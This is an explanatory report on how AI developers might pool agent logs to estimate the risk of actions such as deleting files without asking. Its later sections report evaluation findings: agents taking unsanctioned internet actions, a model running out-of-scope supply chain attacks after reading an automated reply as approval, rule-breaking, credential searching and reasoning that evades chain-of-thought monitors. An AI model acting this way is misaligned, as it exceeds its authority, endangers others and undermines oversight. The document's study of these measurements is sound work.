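In the cleanup example, another 10,000 requests from an agent identical to its own would reduce Developer A's standard error from 1.41 to 1.00 points, while 10,000 from Developer B instead would reduce it to 0.31. To reach 0.31 with its own agent, Developer A would need about 210,000 requests in total, so each of B's records reduces the error as much as 20 of A's. This ratio follows from the bound, where one of B's requests adds 0.2 to the expected number of unasked deletions and one of A's adds 0.01.

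The digit test shows the same pattern. The total number of records is the same in every column of the table, but the balanced estimator's error falls from 2.50 to 0.53 points when most of the records come from the policy that resembles the target. An analyst who kept the original mix would need about 22 times as many records for the same improvement.

Pooling logs from systems that behave differently helps only if some of the logs include the action being assessed. If Developer A wanted to know what would happen if its agent made a backup before each deletion, logs of 2,000 deletions without a backup would not help. Logs from a system that favours the actions being assessed can be more useful than logs of random behaviour. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) simulated a target policy that chose among the ten actions most likely to succeed. Estimates were close to the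 truth when the logging policy favoured such actions, but were often far too high or too low when it chose uniformly at random.

The other system can belong to the same company. If an earlier version of Developer A's agent deleted unasked in 20% of requests, and its log still exists, that log is as useful as B's under the assumptions here. A developer should check the logs of its old versions before asking a competitor. Pooling with other companies is more useful to a developer whose agents have always been cautious.

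Biswas and Zhu studied how to buy records from sources with different prices. Under their method, a developer buys one record at a time from whichever source is expected to reduce variance most per unit of cost, and updates the estimates as results arrive. When the developer is assessing several policies, the method focuses on the one with the least precise estimate. In simulations and in a test based on data from an AIDS clinical trial, it did better than standard ways of dividing a budget. In the cleanup agent example, Developer A would pay up to 20 times as much for one of B's records as for one more of its own.

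### What contributors have to record

Each contributor needs the five-part entries described earlier, for uneventful occasions as well as harmful ones, and a note of which version of its agent acted. Contributors also need to describe situations in the same terms, sort actions by the same rules, and use the same definition of harm and the same follow-up period.

Small differences in how developers record outcomes can greatly distort the pooled estimate. If Developer B watched each session for only ten minutes, and three-quarters of losses were discovered later, its log would show 10 losses instead of 40. The balanced estimate would fall from 2% to about 0.6%. No one could detect the missing losses from the pooled data, and the small standard error would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

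The balanced estimator also needs information that no single log contains. For each unasked deletion by Developer A's agent, the analyst must know how likely Developer B's agent would have been to do the same with that request, and vice versa. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues call this a "very mild assumption", since a company can keep the code of its own old systems. It is much harder to meet between competitors, because Developer B would have to run its agent on requests from A's customers or let someone else do so. The weighted estimator avoids this, because each developer can share only its own estimate and variance, but it brings back the problem of a log with no losses.

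Federated methods, in which participants keep their raw records and share only summaries or model updates, could reduce how much data developers have to share. In the simplest version of the cleanup example, Developer A would send the totals "10,000 requests, 100 expected unasked deletions, 2 losses" and Developer B would send its own, which is enough for the balanced estimate. If the agents' choices depended on the type of folder, the developers would have to break the totals down by type. Research on federated methods also covers harder problems. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concerns tasks with many steps. According to its subtitle, "collaborative" coverage suffices, which is the same idea as support in the pool as a whole. *Fed-CausalDiff* (2026) addresses federated policy evaluation directly.

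### When nobody recorded the propensities

Missing propensities have long been a practical obstacle. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual* (2016) presented what it described as the first public dataset with accurately logged propensities for learning from this kind of feedback.

In theory, an analyst can estimate the propensities afterwards without losing precision. Kallus and colleagues proved that the efficiency bound is the same when the logging policies are unknown. The doubly robust estimator reaches that bound if the estimated propensities and the outcome model improve fast enough as the logs grow. When the agents treat all folders alike, the analyst can simply count 2,100 unasked deletions in 20,000 requests and divide the losses by the deletions.

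Counting fails if the agent's choice depended on something missing from the log. In the earlier example with build output and other folders, an analyst who didn't know the folder type would get the raw loss rate of 0.56% instead of 2%. Pooling more logs that also omit the folder type would not correct the error.

Ordinary errors in estimating propensities are less serious, and some barely change the balanced estimate. If an analyst put Developer A's propensity at 0.7% instead of 1%, the estimate from A's log alone would rise from 2% to 2.9%, but the balanced estimate would rise only to 2.03%. The balanced estimate is most sensitive to errors in the propensity of the developer whose agent takes the action most often, so the same proportional error for Developer B, 14% instead of 20%, would raise it to 2.8%.

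Huh and Seo's estimator without an outcome model had a lower error than the three older estimators in all 276 comparisons when the propensities were known, and in 262 when they were estimated. To keep weights from becoming huge, Huh and Seo mixed a 1% share of uniformly random choice into each estimated policy. For an agent that either deletes or asks, this would raise an estimated deletion probability of 0.1% to about 0.6% and cut the weight of a loss from 1,000 to 167. Like capping, it would make a rarely taken action look safer than it is.

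Guesses about what an agent would do in situations it never faced can be worse. *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization* (2024) estimates each participant's policy by counting its past actions, and treats all actions as equally likely in any situation missing from that participant's data. If an agent can either ask first or delete without asking, this method would put the chance that it deletes without asking in an unfamiliar kind of folder at 50%, even if it almost always asks.

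### The most informative partner may take the most risks

Developer B's log is valuable because B's agent takes actions that Developer A's agent avoids. About 40 of B's users lost files in the process, compared with about 2 of A's.

When harms are rare, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many harmful outcomes the records contain. The pool's 42 losses give a relative error of about 1/√42, or 15%, which is the 0.31 points calculated above. If Developer A collected 210,000 requests of its own to reach the same precision, about 42 of its users would lose files. Pooling requires as many losses for the same precision, but it lets Developer A learn from losses that have already happened to other developers' customers.

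The two developers also benefit unequally from the exchange. Adding A's log reduces B's standard error for unasked deletions only from 0.32 to 0.31 points. The log is more useful to B for estimating how often users lose files when the agent asks first, because A's 9,900 requests of that kind would cut the standard error by about a third. But B might reasonably feel that it was giving away the information that was harder to get.

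A sharing scheme that rewarded contributors for the precision they add would give the largest rewards for records of risky behaviour. Rewards would also be larger for records from situations where harm is most likely, because σ² in the bound is about 24 times as large for a folder with a 5% chance of loss as for one with a 0.2% chance. A scheme could remove the incentive to produce such records by accepting only logs that predate its announcement, though those logs would become less relevant as agents and users changed.

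If the scheme worked, later logs would also contain fewer informative records. Suppose Developer B sees the 2% loss rate and makes its agent as cautious as A's. The two companies' next 20,000 requests would contain about 200 deletions made without asking, instead of 2,100, and an estimate of the loss rate from those requests alone would have a standard error of 1.00 percentage points.

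## What is lost when developers share only choices or only incidents?

Outsiders can learn something about a company's systems even when it shares no logs. Anyone who uses a rival's cleanup agent can see whether it asks before deleting, and users who lose files sometimes complain in public. An observer might therefore know what a company chose but not how that choice turned out, or know about some of the harm but not the occasions when nothing went wrong. Economists have studied the first problem as part of observational learning, or learning from what others do. Epidemiologists are familiar with the second.

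### Copying a safeguard without seeing its results

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour and published it the same year.

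Suppose developers use this process to choose between approval prompts and automatic backups as a safeguard for a cleanup agent. One of them is better for every developer, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each developer runs a private trial that points to the better safeguard 70% of the time.

The first developer chooses the option its trial favours. If the first developer chooses prompts and the second developer's trial also favours prompts, the second chooses prompts too. If the second trial favours backups, the two trials cancel out and the second developer tosses a coin.

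If the first two developers both chose prompts, the third knows that the first trial favoured prompts and that the second probably did. Its own trial can't outweigh that, so it chooses prompts whatever the trial found. The fourth developer therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice, and it also chooses prompts whatever its own trial found. This is an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. If the first two developers made different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third relies on its own trial, as the first did.

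Suppose backups are in fact better. The first two developers both choose backups with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595, and both choose prompts with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process starts again. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong safeguard is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about one in four.

A developer that followed only its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time. Seeing other developers' choices would reduce this only to about 25%, no matter how many developers there are. If 21 developers shared their trial results and followed the majority result, they would be wrong 2.6% of the time.

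Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also cites field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

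AI developers may do the same with safeguards, though this is an inference. If they do, ten companies' use of approval prompts might reflect evidence from only two trials. Unlike developers in the model, real developers can also learn from their own logs after they choose. But a company that uses prompts learns little about how backups would have worked, and its competitors don't see its results.

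Even a few published results would help. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, people are in the correct cascade by the 1,000th decision with probability 0.81. The probability rises to 0.86 if an average of one further piece of evidence becomes public over the 1,000 decisions, and to 0.98 with an average of ten. A cascade is easy to break because it rests on only a few people's evidence, even if millions have copied them.

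New public evidence benefits everyone once a cascade has begun, but very unreliable evidence released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because the early choices then reveal less about private evidence. The same paper points out that it may be better to hide the first several people's choices until all of them have decided. For developers, this would mean running their trials and choosing safeguards before looking at what competitors do.

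Smith and Sørensen (2000) changed the model by letting private evidence vary in strength. In the example, two matching choices are right about 75% of the time, so a third developer with a more reliable trial would follow its own result. If private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, someone eventually gets enough to break any wrong cascade, but if its strength is limited, a wrong cascade can last forever. A developer with thousands of outcomes has strong evidence, but only about actions its own agent takes.

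Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can stall when people have different preferences and can't see each other's. For example, a company might choose approval prompts because its hospital customers demand them, and competitors could mistake that choice for evidence that prompts prevent more losses.

### Results without the choices behind them

Suppose instead that developers publish how often users lose files, but not whether their agents asked first. Wolitzky (2018) studied this situation in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*. In his model, people choose between a familiar option and a new one after seeing the outcomes of some earlier people, but not their choices.

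In an example with invented numbers, users lose files in 1% of requests when an agent asks before deleting, and in either 2% or 3% when it deletes without asking. Nobody knows which of the two rates is correct. The time saved by not asking would justify a rate of 2%, but not 3%.

If every developer starts by deleting without asking, the industry's loss rate will be 2% or 3%, and developers who see the higher rate will start asking first. But if the true rate for unasked deletions is 3% and half the developers have switched, the industry's rate will be 2%, the average of 1% for those who ask and 3% for those who don't. It would also be 2% if unasked deletions had a loss rate of 2% and nobody had switched. More figures would not help anyone tell these cases apart, so new developers would fall back on their initial belief, which in the model favours the new option.

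Even in the best case, then, half the developers would keep taking an action that isn't worth the risk. Wolitzky proves that this kind of failure persists no matter how many outcomes people see, as long as the first people to choose weren't already well informed. The failure occurs with what he calls cost-saving innovations, which save money or effort but always make a bad outcome more likely.

Wolitzky's main example is fertiliser. Maize farmers in western Kenya get the largest harvest from one teaspoon per plant but the most profit from half a teaspoon, and cutting from one teaspoon to half would raise their net income by about a quarter. Neighbours can see the harvest more easily than the amount of fertiliser. Wolitzky also cites a review of 2,128 cost-effectiveness results in medicine, in which 72% of the innovations improved care at a higher cost and only 1.6% saved money but made care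 worse. He acknowledges that this pattern has many other possible explanations.

New protections are easier to learn about. Suppose backups cost money and might reduce losses from 1% to 0.2%, or might barely reduce them at all. If they work and developers adopt them, the loss rate falls, so developers are right to read a low rate as good news. Wolitzky shows that people adopt innovations of this kind efficiently once they have seen enough outcomes over enough time. Published loss rates are therefore better for finding new safeguards than for deciding whether to relax an old one. Developer A's question about deleting without asking is of the second kind, which is harder to answer.

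Customer details can help even when actions stay hidden. Suppose that in the good case, unasked deletion adds 1 percentage point to every user's loss rate, while in the bad case it adds 2 points for most users and 4 for video editors. If all developers delete unasked in the good case and half do in the bad case, the average increase for most users is 1 point either way. For video editors it is 1 point in the good case and 2 in the bad case, so developers can tell the cases apart from video editors' loss rates. Wolitzky proves that seeing each person's type as well as their outcome generally restores efficient learning in large samples.

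*Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) describes another way for results to become uninformative. In one example, people succeed 75% of the time when they choose the better option and 25% of the time when they choose the worse one. If they are equally likely to choose correctly whichever option is better, the overall success rate will be the same either way, so observers can't use it to tell which option is better.

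Good private evidence can make this worse. In the same example, learning can get stuck if private evidence is strong enough to move someone from a 50% belief to below about 30% or above about 70%. With weaker evidence, learning almost always succeeds. This is because strong private evidence makes people's choices harder for others to predict, which makes their results harder to interpret. In Wolitzky's earlier model, which has a very large population and no fixed order of decisions, informative private evidence instead helps people learn. The theory therefore doesn't show whether better internal testing at each company would make published loss rates more or less useful to the others.

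In both models, the difficulty comes from hidden actions. Developers could avoid it by labelling each result with the action that led to it, as long as some developers still take the action being assessed.

### Forty incidents and no denominator

Incident reports often describe the action the system took. Suppose several developers share 40 incidents in which users lost files, and the agent had deleted files without asking in 30 of them. These reports don't show that deleting without asking is the riskier action.

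The missing information is exposure, which here means how many requests the agents handled in each way. If agents deleted without asking in 10% of all cleanup requests, then 10% of requests produced 30 incidents and the other 90% produced 10. The ratio of the two risks is:

(30 / 0.10) / (10 / 0.90) = 300 / 11.1 = 27

Deleting without asking would be 27 times as risky as asking. If agents deleted without asking in 80% of requests, the ratio would be (30 / 0.80) / (10 / 0.20) = 37.5 / 50 = 0.75, so deleting without asking would be a quarter less risky than asking.

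| Share of requests with unasked deletion | Risk compared with asking first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 75% | The same |
| 80% | 0.75 times |

Collecting more incident reports would not solve the problem. Even if there were 4,000 reports, and 3,000 of them followed unasked deletions, every number in the table would be the same.

The shares also differ between companies and change over time. If a developer's agent starts deleting things without being asked twice as often, incidents of that kind will roughly double even if each deletion is as safe as before. A competitor who reads only the incident reports could conclude that the agent has become more dangerous.

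### Adding a sample of uneventful requests

Each developer can fix this without sharing every log by adding a random sample of requests in which nothing went wrong. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. They compare how common a suspected cause is among people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls).

Suppose the 40 incidents came from 100,000 requests, and the developers add 400 uneventful requests, chosen at random, as controls. If agents deleted without asking in 10% of all requests, they will have done so in about 40 of the controls and asked first in about 360.

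| | Deleted without asking | Asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Sampled uneventful requests | 40 | 360 |

The odds of unasked deletion are 30 to 10 among the incidents and 40 to 360 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives (30 × 360) / (10 × 40) = 27, the same ratio as before. This is a ratio of odds rather than of risks, but the two are almost identical when incidents are rare.

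The approximate 95% interval runs from 12 to 59. With all 99,960 uneventful requests instead of 400, it would run from 13 to 55. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 40 incidents, so 440 records are almost as informative as 100,000. A developer worried about exposing customer data or trade secrets would need to share far fewer records.

An analyst can also calculate the actual loss rates from the sample if the developers reveal what fraction of uneventful requests they sampled. Here it was about 1 in 250, so the 40 sampled deletions made without asking represent about 10,000. Thirty losses in 10,000 such deletions is a rate of 0.3%, compared with about 0.01% when the agent asked. Without the sampling fraction, an analyst would know that deleting without asking was 27 times as risky as asking, but not whether either risk was large.

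Recorded propensities offer another way to make the estimate. In the basic importance-weighted estimate, every uneventful request adds zero to the sum. If the agents chose to delete unasked with probability 0.1 on every request, each of the 30 losses has a weight of 10, and 300 divided by 100,000 requests again gives 0.3%. The developers would need to share only the incidents, their propensities and the total number of requests. Outsiders could not check the propensities from these data, but a random sample of requests would help, because about 10% of the sample would be unasked deletions if the propensities were correct.

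A case-control sample can't fill every gap:

- Like full logs, it can't show the risk of an action that no agent took.
- Analysts can correct for agents' tendency to delete unasked where it is safest only if both groups of records describe the folder.
- The controls must represent all uneventful requests. If a company samples only customers who agreed to share data, and those customers use approval prompts more than others do, unasked deletion will look too rare and therefore too risky.

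Companies should also draw their samples separately and label them, so that analysts can compare actions within each company before combining the results. Otherwise a difference between two companies' customers could look like a difference between the actions.

### Who reports, and what they leave out

The ratio of 27 is also correct only if users were equally likely to report a loss in both situations. Suppose they report 60% of losses when the agent deleted without asking, but only 20% when they had approved the deletion and perhaps felt responsible. The 30 and 10 reported incidents would then represent 50 losses of each kind. The true ratio would be (50 / 0.10) / (50 / 0.90) = 9, and even a perfect random sample of uneventful requests wouldn't reveal the error.

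Wei and Heim note that in many reporting systems, one group submits most of the reports. They describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the US aviation regulator's databases. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. An analyst can use a coverage estimate like this to work out how much the missing cases could change a result. But for harms caused by AI agents, the total number of incidents is unknown. Most of the top contributors to the public AI Incident Database come from civil society groups, and they are unlikely to hear about a loss that only the user and the developer noticed.

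Requiring companies to report everything may not help. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or overwhelm a reporting system with poor and inconsistent data. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. If companies comply, the mandatory reports should be more useful for comparing actions than the voluntary ones, because their coverage will be more complete.

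People who report good results are also self-selected. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) modelled customers who look at a product's ratings, decide whether to buy it and then review it. People tend to buy what they expect to like, so the reviews partly reflect who bought the product. Similarly, users who turn off an agent's approval prompts may be those with good backups. Even if they report few problems, letting the agent delete without asking could still be dangerous for everyone else.

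Readers can sometimes correct for this selection. An earlier version of the paper, *Fast and Slow Learning From Reviews*, found that correcting for it is harder with summary statistics than with the full history of reviews. With a full history, a reader can tell what each customer had seen before buying. The equivalent for agent incidents would be a dated list of reports showing the agent's version and settings, which is more useful than a yearly total.

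Acemoglu and colleagues also found that more information doesn't always make people learn faster, but strictly finer rating systems do. By analogy, a report form that separated "no loss", "restored from backup" and "permanent loss" would probably be more useful than one that asked only whether harm occurred.

Some records leave out failures instead of successes. Denrell argued in 2003 that managers who study successful companies can get a false impression of risky practices, because the companies that tried them and failed are no longer there to study. In an invented example, 100 start-ups let their agents delete files without asking. Half of them double their customers, while the other half lose important files, then all their customers, and close. Another 100 start-ups have their agents ask first, and each gains 20% more customers. On average, the start-ups that let agents delete without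 asking had no growth. But someone who looks only at the surviving companies will see growth of 100% among those that delete without asking and 20% among those that ask.

This bias runs opposite to the hot stove effect, which leads a developer to avoid an action after early bad luck, and to that of a list of incidents, which can make a common and fairly safe action look dangerous. An analyst can't cancel the two errors by combining surviving companies' success stories with a public list of incidents, because nobody knows what fraction of the successes or failures either source contains. Random sampling has the same weakness if it covers only agents still in use. To avoid it, a pool would need logs from withdrawn products and closed companies, including requests where nothing went wrong.

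## When do another system's outcomes mislead?

So far, we have assumed that deleting without asking carries the same 2% risk at both companies. Suppose instead that customers lose wanted files in 2% of these deletions at Developer A but only 0.5% at Developer B, and that neither company knows this.

On average, A's log will contain 2 losses in 100 unasked deletions, and B's will contain 10 in 2,000. The pooled estimate is 12 / 2,100, or 0.57%, with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.25% to 0.89%, and A's true rate of 2% is more than twice the upper limit.

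We can compare this estimate with A's own by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias (the gap between the estimate's average and the truth). A's own log gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1.96 squared percentage points, so its mean squared error is also 1.96. The pooled estimate has a variance of only 0.03, but its bias of 1.43 points adds 2.04, for a total of 2.07. Pooling therefore leaves A's estimate about as far from the truth as before.

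Pooling also hides how little company A knows. A's own interval, from about 0.2% to 7%, makes that obvious, but the pooled interval looks like a good reason to let the agent delete without asking.

More records from B would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. The more records A has, the more pooling worsens its estimate. If A had 100,000 requests, and therefore about 1,000 unasked deletions, the mean squared error of the estimate from A's records alone would fall to 0.20, while that of the pooled estimate would be 1.03, about five times as large.

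With a partner as large as B, simple pooling gives a better estimate than A's own log only if the two true rates are within about 1.4 points of each other, which is roughly the standard error of A's own estimate. A can calculate that standard error, but it lacks the evidence to measure the gap between the companies. It therefore has to consider what might cause a gap and whether that cause would appear in the logs.

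### Different users and different tasks

Analysts can correct for some differences between companies if both companies record them. Suppose that at both companies, deleting without asking loses wanted files 1% of the time in test environments, where programmers try out software, and 5% of the time in live accounts. B's overall loss rate is 1.4% because 90% of its deletions are in test environments. Only 40% of A's requests concern test environments and the other 60% concern live accounts, so A's loss rate would be 3.4% if its agent always deleted without asking.

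Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied when a result from one population can be applied to another. They call an effect transportable if an analyst can calculate it for the new population from experiments in the old one, observations of both, and stated assumptions about how the two differ. Their simplest case is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is:

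P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the characteristic that differs (age, or the type of environment), and the asterisk marks the new population. do(x) means that someone sets the action to x, instead of observing cases where x happened. B's log can replace the trial if B's agent chose its actions partly at random and the log includes propensities.

For Developer A, the sum is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. To calculate this, A only has to count its own requests of each type, and its log doesn't have to contain any unasked deletions.

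The formula fails if the companies differ in something they don't record. Suppose half of B's live accounts have backups and never lose files, while the other half lose files 10% of the time, which gives the 5% average. If only a fifth of A's live accounts have backups, the loss rate across A's live accounts is 8% and A's overall rate is 5.2%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 3.4%.

Reweighting can even create an error. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the trial records people's language skills but not their age. New Yorkers might score differently from people in Los Angeles because they are older, or because they learn the language younger. If the age distribution is the same in both cities, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skills makes it wrong.

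Folder names could cause the same trouble. Suppose half the folders at each company are disposable, with a 1% loss rate, and half are valuable, with a 5% loss rate, so the true rate is 3% at both. The logs record only whether a folder's name contains "temp". B's customers use "temp" in the names of all their disposable folders and no others. A's customers use it for only a fifth of their disposable folders, or 10% of all their folders. Reweighting B's results to match A's mix of folder names gives 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%, although B's unadjusted rate of 3% was correct for A.

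Choosing the weights is also harder when the action itself changes the characteristic. Suppose users who look at a folder within a day can usually restore it, so their loss rate is 1%, compared with 5% for users who don't. A's users look within a day after 90% of all requests, mostly because the agent has just asked them a question, but after only 30% of deletions made without asking. Weighting by the 90% gives a loss rate of 1.4%, and weighting by the 30% gives 3.8%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the second calculation is right if the companies differ only in how the action affects this behaviour.

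This case is encouraging for a developer with a small log. A's 100 unasked deletions are too few to measure a loss rate well, but they are enough to estimate how often users look, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That uncertainty adds only about 0.2 points of error to the estimated loss rate, whereas using A's own losses alone would give a standard error of 1.9 points.

To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose workings might differ between the two populations. The analyst assumes that unmarked variables work the same way in both. If the analyst marks everything, no result carries over. The data alone can't show where the marks belong. Both explanations of the folder names, for instance, fit the same records, so someone has to know why A's customers name folders differently. Pearl and Bareinboim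 write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Companies that pool their logs would have to publish the assumptions too.

### The same action, carried out differently

Two agents can both delete without asking but differ in how carefully they do it. OpenAI tests whether its models can complete a task without overwriting changes the user has made in the meantime. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family scored 0.81 and 0.73. The test is deliberately hard, so these aren't the rates customers would see. Still, even among these four models from one company, judging the strongest by the weakest's logs could considerably overstate how dangerous it is.

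Models also differ in skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave four of them the same expert-level cybersecurity tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, average pass rates ranged from 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 71.4% for GPT-5.5. An agent that often fails will have a different record of harm from one that usually succeeds, even if both attempt the same things.

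Outcomes also depend on a system's tools, instructions and safeguards. OpenAI had given its earlier models extra cautious prompts to prevent overwriting, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. A log that named only the model would not include this difference. AISI reported that when it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by a single model. AISI had allowed internet access without explicitly telling the agents how they could use it, and OpenAI says AISI considers this a potential contributing cause. A developer whose product has no open internet access could not estimate its own risk from those 19 actions.

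Another simulated AISI test shows that the effect of asking first can depend on who answers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, often asked for permission before an attack outside the scope of its task, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In the cleanup example, asking protects files only if a person reads the question, so results from a product that approves everything automatically would make asking look useless.

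### When the difference is in the records

B's 10 losses in 2,000 deletions might instead reflect a true loss rate of 2%, the same as A's, with three-quarters of the losses missing because B stopped watching too soon. A should not rely on B's results if B is really safer. But if B only missed three-quarters of its losses, an analyst should multiply its count by four and can then pool the two logs.

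B could find out which is true by contacting a random sample of users a month later. Among 500 users whose folders its agent had deleted without asking, about 10 would have lost files if the true rate were 2%, and 2 or 3 if it were 0.5%.

Even a single company can struggle to keep its measurements comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation method. Competitors would probably have to run the same grader over samples of each other's records before they could trust a comparison.

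A grader can also catch more of one model's bad actions than another's. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the improvement in Astra's record could therefore come from weaker detection, though possibly very little, because the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to try.

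### How far apart AI systems are on the same test

AISI's comparisons avoid some of these problems because several models face the same tasks. In one set of cyber tests, the institute checked whether models broke the rules to reach a solution. The Decoder reports that this happened in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The standard deviation of these rates is 2.6 points, but some of that is chance. Assuming every model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, which had 475, the spread without chance variation would be around 2 points.

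The differences were much larger in the simulations of out-of-scope attacks. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, and the standard deviation across the three was about 15 points. GPT-5.5 and Sol had almost the same results on rule-breaking, so similar results on one behaviour don't justify pooling records of another. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and Help Net Security notes that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation.

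These figures measure how often a system takes an action, not what happens afterwards. Differences in how often systems act are useful in a pool, as the comparison of A and B with equal risks showed. They are a problem in long tasks, where many other steps follow the decision to delete. If one agent checks its work afterwards and another goes on to clear the recycle bin, the same deletion will have different outcomes.

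OpenAI's own results ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Drawing on an earlier incident, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. Across all its alignment evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two tests used different tasks and settings, so both results could be correct, but someone who had only one of them would have been wrong about which model did worse in the other setting.

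The ranking can also depend on the type of misbehaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, points out that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. A total of all flags would hide this difference.

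### Borrowing part of the evidence

Developer A doesn't have to accept B's evidence entirely or ignore it. Partial pooling is a weighted compromise between a developer's own estimate and the average for the group:

estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = t² / (t² + s²)

In the second line, s is the standard error of the developer's own estimate and t is the standard deviation of the true rates across developers. For A, s is 1.4 points. If t is 0.7 points, w is 0.49 / (0.49 + 1.96), or 20%. If the loss rate in A's log is 2% and the group average is 0.5%, the compromise is 0.8%. With 100,000 requests, s would fall to 0.44 points, w would rise to 71%, and the compromise would be 1.6%.

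The table shows the mean squared error for A if its true rate is 2% and the group average is exactly 0.5%.

| Method | A has 10,000 requests | A has 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A's own log | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| Full pooling with B | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| Partial pooling | 1.52 | 0.28 |

A's rate is unusually far from the average, at about twice the typical spread. Across developers whose rates have that spread, partial pooling would give an average error of only 0.39 with a log the size of A's smaller one. It keeps the error low by moving every developer's estimated rate towards the average, so the riskiest developer still looks safer than it is.

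The spread between developers is hard to estimate, because two companies provide only one gap. AISI's tests provide a few more, but the results differ greatly by behaviour. If AISI had only 50 runs of a new model, those runs would get about a fifth of the weight for rule-breaking, with a spread of 2 points, and over 90% for out-of-scope attacks, with a spread of 15 points. These are rough figures, based on five models for rule-breaking and three for out-of-scope attacks. AISI has published HiBayES, a tool for this general kind of statistical modelling in language model evaluations.

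Partial pooling also assumes that A has no reason to expect a higher or lower rate than everyone else. If A knows that fewer of its customers keep backups, it should adjust for that before pooling.

*Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization* (Gupta and Kallus, 2019) shows that pooling can help even when the problems are unrelated. It builds on a 1956 result by the statistician Charles Stein. For three or more averages of normally distributed data with known variance, a pooled procedure always has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each average separately.

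Gupta and Kallus extend the idea from estimates to decisions. In one simulation, a seller chooses stock levels for 10,000 products with only 20 past observations of demand for each. Running out costs nine times as much as having stock left over. Their method replaces each product's data with a weighted mixture of its own data and data from the other products. This removed over 80% of the loss that came from not knowing the true demand.

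Pooling works because a decision based on 20 observations can change a lot if one of them is missing. Adding data from other products makes the decision more stable but less suited to the product it is for, so the method uses the data to choose how much to add. Pooling helps most when there are many problems with little data on each, and for some kinds of problem it doesn't help.

AI developers are in a less favourable position because there are only a few at the frontier, and the method is guaranteed to find the right amount of mixing only as the number of problems grows large. The gain is also in the total across all problems, so individual results can get worse. A chain of shops can accept worse decisions for one product if the others more than compensate, but an AI developer has no such reason to accept a worse estimate of its own risks for the benefit of its competitors.

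### Testing before pooling

One precaution is to check whether two logs differ and pool them only if they don't. OpenAI checks for differences between its models with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. When OpenAI compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, it treated a difference as significant if that probability was below 10%.

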